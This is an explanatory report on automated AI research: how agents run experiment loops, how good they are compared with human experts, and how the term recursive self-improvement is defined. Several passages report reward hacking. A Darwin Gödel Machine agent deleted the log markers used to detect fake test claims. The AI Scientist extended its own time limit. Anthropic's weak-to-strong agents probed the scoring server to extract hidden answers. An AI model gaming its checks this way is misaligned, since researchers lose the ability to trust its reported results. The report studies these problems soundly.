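# Automated AI Research: How It Works, What It Does to the Pace of AI, and How Society Is Responding

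## What is automated AI research?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems. That work includes coming up with ideas, writing code, preparing data, running experiments, training and testing models, and making the many decisions along the way. The industry calls this work AI research and development, or AI R&D. This report calls it "AI research" for short. A few years ago, people did nearly all of it. In 2026, the leading companies give a large and growing share of it to their own models.

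Automated AI research differs from other kinds of automation because its product, a better AI model, can help build the next model. Some researchers expect this loop to speed up AI progress enormously, while others see the technology as one more generation of software tools. The two groups often use the same words for different things, so it helps to start with what the work consists of.

### How companies make a frontier model

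A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Developing one begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a new way of rewarding good answers during training. Engineers turn each idea into code. Other staff collect or generate data, which can include text, worked problems or simulated environments where a model practises tasks and software scores the results. The team then tries the idea on small models, because small runs cost little and plenty of ideas fail. The ideas that work go into a large training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's billions of internal numbers over weeks or months. Staff watch the run for crashes and for signs that the model is learning the wrong thing. After tests of ability and safety, the company's leaders decide whether to release the model, hold it back or keep training.

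OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of its own research, describes much the same chain and notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. Automation that makes one step ten times faster achieves little if the next step stays slow.

The process requires computing power ("compute") and human labour. Compute is used for small experiments, the large training run and, increasingly, running the AI models that help with the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the labour between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. The two jobs overlap, and some necessary work falls outside both. *Will artificial intelligence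 soon escape human control?*, an Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times, gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. According to the article, AI will probably take longer to learn to do that than to take over the coding.

### Agents, research systems and taste

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. For example, it can open a file, change it, run the program, read the error message and try again, whereas a plain chatbot stops after producing an answer.

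*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how AI changed work there. Until 2023 people wrote the code. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 coding agents edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and passing hours of work to other agents. Unlike a single coding agent, an automated research system carries out several stages of research with little human direction. It consists of one or more agents and the software around them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a system whose agents proposed and tested hypotheses on an open safety problem and shared findings with one another, though people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

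Picking the problem takes research taste, the skill of choosing which questions to pursue and which experiments to run. Anthropic's description of it includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Taste is difficult to automate because feedback on it comes late and is hard to interpret. Researchers can check a program by running its tests, but a bad research direction may look fine for months. In June 2026, Anthropic still saw Claude as far behind skilled people at choosing goals, even though it could match or beat them at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

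Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, inside the company. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start working with new models before the public can. Outsiders who judge the state of automation from the products on sale are therefore looking at somewhat older tools than the staff have.

### From tool to successor

"Automated AI research" can refer to three different situations. AI can be a tool that speeds up parts of a person's job. It can lead a task under supervision, where a person asks for a result in general terms, then checks and approves what comes back. Or it can build its own successor alone, with no person choosing the goals or judging the outcome. Toner and colleagues' definition covers all three because it includes any use of AI that accelerates AI research. That breadth is sensible for a survey, but it makes headlines easy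 to misread. For example, "AI writes most of our code" can be true when AI is only a tool, and it does not imply that a model could build the next one unaided.

The research group Epoch AI offers a finer scale. Economists track automation using the US government's O*NET database, which describes about 1,000 jobs by the tasks they involve, but those tasks are far too broad for studying AI research. One entry for computer scientists is, roughly, to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a replacement with more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI does. The right-hand column below follows one invented case, a training run that keeps crashing, through the levels.

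| Level | Epoch AI's meaning | The crashing training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and hunts for the fault unaided |
| 1 | Marginal: handy for lookups or brainstorming | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while a person drives and reviews everything | A model summarises the logs and drafts a test; the engineer checks it and runs it |
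| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | The engineer names the suspects; an agent tests each one; the engineer decides what to try next and assembles the fix |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves | The engineer asks why the run crashes; an agent finds the cause and tests a fix; the engineer approves it |
| 5 | Autonomous: works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the crashes, fixes the cause and restarts the run |

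An incident at Anthropic came close to level 4. According to the company, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days. The case falls short of level 5 because a person still had to hand over the problem. Anthropic has since adopted Epoch AI's scale in its own reporting. By its count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026 and was fully autonomous in none of it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

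The scale is useful, but Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. It also points out that a list of today's human tasks may miss progress that AI systems make in other ways. For instance, people write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but agents may not need to. An average across sixty tasks is also a poor guide to the pace of research, because a single slow task that everything else depends on could limit the speed of the whole process.

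### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than the technology. In an essay written in 1964 and published in 1965, I. J. Good, one of the first computer scientists, described an "ultraintelligent machine". Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. The first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms that writers have since coined for this idea. One is the "proportionality thesis", the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 name for the assumption that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good took this for granted, but if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the explosion may never come.

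Two designs for self-improving programs appeared in the same 2007 book, *Artificial General Intelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, described a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself so that it could keep improving. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal better. AI companies today use a much lower standard than proof. They try a change and measure whether it helped.

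The idea of automated AI research has shifted over time from a program that edits itself to software that does the work of a research staff. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson described systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls this the "easy" kind of recursive self-improvement, in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AI. In the "hard" kind, an AI rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals. The companies' stated goal is the easy kind.

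In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Pachocki added that the latter was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". The two systems differ roughly in scope. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) explains that the 2028 system should handle entire research projects on its own.

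On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That puts the intern somewhere around levels 3 and 4 on Epoch AI's scale. By OpenAI's figures, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. People also set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An automated researcher in the full sense would have to take over much of that judgement.

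### What counts as recursive self-improvement

AI companies' favourite term for where this leads is recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they define it differently, so one can say that RSI has begun and another that it has not without disagreeing about the facts. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". That same month, OpenAI reported "early signs" of RSI in today's systems in a policy blueprint, meaning that AI was already speeding up AI development. OpenAI calls the end point "full RSI" and admits that it does not know how to get there safely. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", but conceded that the process was not yet fully automated.

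On the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI), any contribution from AI to the next model counts, and RSI has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Toner and colleagues add that companies use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, jobs that once needed human judgement. But a definition this loose rules out very little. Programmers have long used compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, to build the next version of the same compiler without worrying about an intelligence explosion.

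Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has offered a middle position. Cunningham quotes his distinction between a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies shows a compounding speed-up. AI-written code alone does not meet the prosaic definition, because each gain must also help produce the next. Finding out whether that is happening requires measurement. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), sets a standard closer to the maximalist version. Yang does not yet consider AI-written code genuine self-improvement, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and AI is not good enough at judging its own results.

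### A feedback loop or a better spreadsheet?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed-door workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts that lasted a day and a half. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report published in January 2026, explains that today's use of AI in research looks to some observers like the early stage of the loop that Good described. Others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. They see it as very useful but no reason to expect machines to take over the work.

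Toner and colleagues found that the two readings rest on different assumptions about how automation proceeds. In one scenario, AI starts by making research perhaps 20% more productive, then takes on harder tasks, and the boost grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond as each improvement helps to clear the next obstacle. This process could stall if a given amount of research effort and compute yields too little progress to sustain it. Another possibility follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI makes four-fifths of the work instantaneous and people do the remaining fifth at their old speed, the whole goes only five times faster, however good the AI gets at its share. Progress might also keep creating new kinds of tasks that only people can do, so that research moves quickly and people stay at the centre of it.

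The workshop found that evidence may not settle this disagreement in time, because each side can explain the other's best examples in its own terms. When models fumbled with a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could point to a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over a new set of tasks, optimists see momentum, while sceptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that the rest are different.

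The spreadsheet comparison looks weaker than it did in July 2025, because AI can take a vague complaint about crashing jobs and work out for itself how to investigate, which no spreadsheet has done. But when OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work in August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it, roughly as someone who expects a bottleneck would have predicted. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, doubts that there will be a single recognisable moment when AI research becomes automated, and expects nearly all of the automation to happen out of public view.

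## How does an AI system carry out research by itself?

Nearly every automated research system runs the same loop. An agent proposes something to try, writes the code, proof or laboratory recipe to test it, and runs the test. A program, a person, another model or a machine in a lab then scores the outcome. The agent records what it tried and the score, then rereads its notes to choose what to try next. The loop may repeat hundreds of times, often with several agents sharing one set of notes.

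A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so without notes on disk listing its earlier failures, an agent on its third day would repeat those of its first. Systems differ in how they choose the next step. The simplest repeatedly change the best version so far, some keep a population of versions, and some let the model choose.

The biggest difference is where the score comes from. A timer gives a score in minutes and costs almost nothing, while a cell culture takes days and requires a technician. An AI reviewer is quick and cheap but sometimes gives nonsense a high score.

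### An automatic score

The easiest design to understand is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. In it, an AI coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. The second, about 630 lines long, holds the model and its training code, all of which the agent may change. The third is a page of plain English in which a person tells the agent what to explore.

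Every experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes. The score is the number of bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better. Data Science Dojo and VibeCodeHQ both describe the loop, which comes to roughly this (the scores and the four experiments at the bottom are invented):

```
best = score of the unmodified training code      # 1.000
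write the baseline in the log

repeat until a person stops it:
    read the instructions, the code and the log
    change one thing in the training code
    train for 5 minutes
    score = bits per byte on unseen text
    if the run crashed:      undo the change
    else if score < best:    keep the change; best = score
    else:                    undo the change
    write the change and its score in the log

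# 1  raise the learning rate     0.994    keep    best = 0.994
# 2  add a layer                 1.003    undo    best = 0.994
# 3  double the batch size       crash    undo    best = 0.994
# 4  lower the weight decay      0.991    keep    best = 0.991
```

Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and according to Fortune (2026), it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. A success rate of under 3% would make this work tedious for a person, but it is little problem for an agent. Trying 700 things against the same test text will also turn up a few that look good by luck. Karpathy therefore applied the 20 changes to a larger (still fairly small) model, and it trained 11% faster, so at least some of the gains were real.

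Anthropic uses a similar loop as a standard test of its new models. Claude gets code that trains a small model and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. So using a better model to propose changes can, by itself, make a loop like this far more productive.

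Under Autoresearch's keep-or-undo rule, the agent discards any change that hurts by itself, even if it would help in combination with another, and may never try it again. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, gets around this by borrowing from biological evolution. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve stores the scored versions in a database. At each turn, it puts a few of them in a prompt with their scores and asks Google's Gemini models for an edit. A fast, cheap model supplies most of the edits, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on each new version first, then harder ones if it passes. Lower-scoring programs can stay in the database, because one of them may contain a trick that improves a later program.

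*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. According to Google, a scheduling rule the system wrote recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Google also reports that the system found a better way to split up one calculation, which made that calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of its own model family, but people chose the calculation and wrote the test used to judge the system's solutions.

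*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the evolutionary idea to the agent itself. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which had to prove that a change to its own code would help before making it, but it uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, shows that agent records of tasks it failed, and has it edit its own code. The new agent is then tested on coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still do basic programming. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. The improvements were ones a good engineer might have made, such as better tools for viewing and editing files and a step that generates several solutions and ranks them.

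The language model inside the agent never changed, so the machine was improving only the software around it. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming they had run tests when they had not. They scored this using special markers in the agents' logs, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

### An AI reviewer

A research paper doesn't come with a number to minimize, as a training run does. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, therefore built a system in which a language model both writes papers and reviews them. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. The system started from a small working experiment that people had written. A language model brainstormed ideas, searched the literature to see whether someone had already published them, edited the code, ran the experiments, drew the plots and wrote up the results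 as a paper. Another model call then reviewed the paper using the guidelines of a major machine learning conference. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce.

The team compared the AI reviewer's accept-or-reject decisions with the actual outcomes of 500 conference submissions. After adjusting for the fact that most papers get rejected, the AI was right about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Random guessing would score 50%, so the human standard that the AI matched was rather low.

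A second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), did not need human-written starting code. It explored several lines of experiment at once and continued the promising ones. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The human reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough to get in, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. The paper reported that a technique meant to help neural networks combine familiar pieces in new ways did not help.

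This was the first fully AI-written paper known to have passed that kind of review, but the standard for acceptance was fairly low. Workshops at such conferences accept perhaps 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% for the main conference. People had also picked the three papers from a larger batch. Sakana's staff judged that none of them was good enough for the main conference, and they found citation errors, such as crediting a well-known type of network from 1997 to a 2016 textbook.

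*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an independent evaluation of the system's first version, reported that five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors and that it labelled long-established techniques as novel. Sakana itself had seen the system edit code to extend a time limit. Models now write far better code, so coding failures would probably be rarer. Reliable reviewing is a harder problem, because a system that optimises for favourable reviews will learn to write what reviewers like, and a well-written paper with a wrong result can get a good review from a person or a machine.

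### The laboratory

Hypotheses in biology and chemistry eventually have to be tested in the lab, but lab tests are slow, so AI systems try to sort the good ideas from the bad first. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, does this by running a tournament between hypotheses.

A scientist types in a research goal. Some agents generate hypotheses from the literature, others criticise them, and a ranking agent stages debates between pairs of hypotheses and picks the winners. Winners gain points and losers lose them under the Elo system used in chess, in which a hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about three times in four. Further agents combine and rework the leading hypotheses, and another passes recurring criticisms back to the rest. The longer the system runs, the higher the top ratings climb. But Elo only rates hypotheses against each other, so one will rank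 first even if all of them are wrong.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, therefore tested some of the winning suggestions in the laboratory. They had asked the system for existing compounds that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. One suggestion was KIRA6, which nobody had proposed for this disease. It reduced the survival of three lines of leukaemia cells, in one case at very low concentrations (a half-maximal effect at 13 nanomolar). Specialists had set the goal and chosen which suggestions to test, and people did the laboratory work. Many compounds that kill cells in a dish never succeed in treating patients.

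Another of the co-scientist's successes shows how hard it can be to tell a discovery from a guess based on published work. A team at Imperial College London asked it how certain genetic parasites of bacteria spread between species. The team had spent years finding the answer but had not yet published it. After two days, the system's top hypothesis matched the team's answer. However, the system could draw on an earlier paper by the same team that already contained much of the reasoning.

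In robot laboratories, machines do the bench work too. The idea goes back at least to Adam, a robot that King, Rowland and colleagues described in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam formed hypotheses about which yeast genes make which enzymes, and tested them by growing yeast. The best-known recent case is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) ran it for 17 days on a list of 58 inorganic materials that computer models predicted to be stable. Software proposed a recipe for each, robots mixed and baked the powders, and an X-ray instrument examined the product. If a recipe failed, the software proposed another. The team reported making 41 of the 58 materials.

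Leeman and colleagues (2024) then reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. In their view, the software had misinterpreted the X-ray patterns, and many of the supposedly new compounds were disordered versions of known ones. The robots had worked, but the program that interpreted the measurements had not, so even feedback from physical experiments can be unreliable if software misinterprets the results.

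### A proof checker

Mathematics has the most reliable feedback of all these fields, thanks to a programming language called Lean. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap. This is close to ideal for an agent, because it quickly finds out that a proof has failed and where.

Logical Intelligence, which builds a system called Aleph, describes a typical arrangement in which ordinary language models break a problem into smaller ones and write candidate proofs for each in Lean. The models then revise the overall plan based on which proofs Lean accepts. Lean can check many proofs at once, which is why large teams of agents suit mathematics so well.

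Such methods became widespread in mathematics in autumn 2026. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September. The AI's own contribution to these solutions varies a lot. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is one of the best-documented cases in which people did little beyond choosing the problem and building the system.

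The conjecture is about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Known speed-ups of that kind mostly rely on a hidden pattern in the input. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis suspected that on random inputs, which almost never have a pattern, a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question could not save exponentially many looks at the data. They turned this into a statement about polynomials. After T looks, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is how much the value changes when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with four bits:

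f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping bit 4 always moves the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 3 has an influence of only 0.01. Bits 1 and 2 each matter only when the other is on, so each has an influence of 0.02. The conjecture is that in any polynomial of this kind that varies, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance and d the degree, however many bits there are. If this is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, works out which polynomial remains, and repeats these steps until the remaining polynomial hardly varies and the answer is clear.

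Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, gave the problem to its own research system, which ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. On the third day, the system had a complete proof, which Lean verified. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, PSI's David Turturean built the system, gave it the problem and checked the results. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) found in the project's published files that AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the Lean code and the first draft of the paper.

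The AI's proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers, most of them at Stanford, had settled a special case in August, and they have since read the full proof and written an exposition of it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives their reading and the Lean certificate as the two reasons to believe the proof. He does not know how much PSI's system contributed compared with the model inside it, so it remains unclear whether the proof required a clever arrangement of agents or whether the same model would have found it in a plain loop.

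The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two weeks later, began differently. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, dates the steps from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 to settle a closely related hypothesis in an easier setting. That argument uses a tool from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. By Alpöge's account, Claude then continued the work in areas where Alpöge was no expert.

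Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The comparison fits the start of the work, when Alpöge picked the mathematical analogy. People call the ability to make such choices research taste, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found the analogy unaided. On Epoch AI's scale, the early weeks look like level 3, with a person directing closely, and the end looks more like level 4.

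Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. (Many outlets reported a 250,000-page written version, but Alpöge later told people that this was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.) Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. Checking the proof, however, took about a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running all 175,187 files through Lean, listing the assumptions that the theorems depend on, replaying every file through the kernel, and repeating the check with a second, independently written kernel. All of it finished without errors.

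Lean checks that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to confirm that this statement is really the famous problem. PSI acknowledges this about its own proof in its published files, and adds that one of its theorems relies on a result by other authors that nobody has put into Lean. Lean's kernel can also have bugs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls past bugs that allowed "proofs" that 0 equals 1 and warns that an AI with enough motivation could exploit such a flaw. Still, by Aaronson's count, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted as of 20 November, while several without one had not held up.

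A correct proof can still be close to useless for understanding. One of OpenAI's 372 results settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its main construction "some alien craziness" in a message quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *Shtetl-Optimized*. An agent can use Lean to check whether a proof is finished, but Lean doesn't check whether anyone has learned anything from it.

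### An open research problem

Most open questions in AI research have no built-in measure of success of the kind that a proof or a timer provides, so somebody has to construct one first. Anthropic tried this in the April 2026 project in which agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers care about this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

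Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, a weak "teacher" with half a billion adjustable numbers and a "student" with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher labels the training examples, with plenty of mistakes, and the student learns from those labels. A method's score is the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

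score = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. In an invented example, the teacher gets 60% right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%. A method that brings the student to 75% closes three quarters of that gap, so it scores 0.75. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

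Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best of them scored 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They could send predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents had reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

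The comparison slightly favors the agents. The two people were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents were free to invent new ones, and 800 hours is several times what two people can work in a week. But even allowing for both differences, going from 0.23 to 0.97 is a large improvement, and the researchers had expected several of the winning ideas to fail.

Wen and colleagues also found that a fixed workflow (propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, test it) made the agents perform worse, because it pushed them into full-scale runs before they had checked whether an idea made sense. Without a fixed workflow, they designed small experiments first. It helped to give each agent a different and rather vague starting direction, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. Without these directions, all nine agents soon drifted towards the same few ideas and progressed much more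 slowly, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

The agents also cheated, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction for a single example, resubmitting everything else unchanged and checking whether the score went up. The team disqualified the entries it caught, but agents kept finding new tricks after each fix. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was as tight as around ten across hundreds of hours.

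Because the agents could query the test as often as they liked, the 0.97 is less informative than the results the researchers got when they tried the methods elsewhere. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, both on data that the agents had not used to develop it. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding. When the team tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

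According to Anthropic's summary, that last test used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it used a different one, which had scored 0.78. The published test therefore did not try the 0.97 method, and nobody has shown that it fails on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that the gain disappeared because of their simple way of drawing out the larger model's judgements. Still, machine learning results often hold on a couple of small models and disappear on a big one, and the agents had found tricks that suited the particular models and data they were using. Anthropic has since given Claude the broader task of training models to do better on several public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery.

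### Why feedback decides

Suppose a system tries a thousand research ideas, of which one in a hundred is good, and its check passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. The system will report 10 real discoveries and about 50 false ones. Running the loop ten times faster produces ten times as many of each, and someone has to sort the real ones from the false. If the check almost never passes a bad idea, as with Lean, the system will report the same 10 discoveries and almost no false ones. A sloppy check is tolerable for a human researcher who tries five ideas a year and looks hard at anything surprising, but not for an automated system that tries hundreds a week.

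The same subject can fall on either side of this line. In the first round of an experiment called First Proof, mathematicians posted ten problems online and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them. AI systems solved at least six. But there was no formal grading, and it was hard to find people who could read the solutions. The organisers found some of them nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard FAS, and could not always tell how much a person had helped.

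Cost matters as much as reliability. Anthropic suggests that if experiments are cheap enough, agents might make up for a lack of research taste by running many of them and stumbling on what a gifted researcher would have guessed. Autoresearch, with its 680 failures, works this way. An agent can test a faster piece of code in seconds and a change to a tiny model in five minutes. But whether a new mix of data helps a frontier model may only become clear after weeks on thousands of chips, and no company can afford 680 failures on that scale. It has to guess from small models, as Anthropic's agents did, and the guess may not carry over to larger ones.

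Agents already do many of the jobs in AI research that have a quick, clear test, but feedback on research taste still takes a long time to arrive. Wen and colleagues expect human effort to move towards designing measures that agents can pursue without gaming them. In their own experiment, people found designing these measures the hardest part, and the agents kept finding ways to game them.

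## How good are AI systems at research compared with human experts?

The best AI systems now match or beat human experts on research tasks that have a clear goal and can be scored quickly, and they usually cost far less. They still do badly at deciding for themselves what would answer a question or whether an answer is good. People who disagree about how close AI is to automating research are often looking at different tests.

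### Ability in human hours

The most famous measure is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and works out how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

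METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the steps. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty. It can be written like this:

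chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical agent with h = 8 hours and k = 1 has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, 80% for a two-hour task and 20% for a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for eight hours. Nor does it mean that the agent can replace an employee for a day, because METR's testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire, and someone who knew the code would often need less time. The horizon is also an average, and an agent's success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks close to its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes,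 GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the update found that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than twenty times o3's figure.

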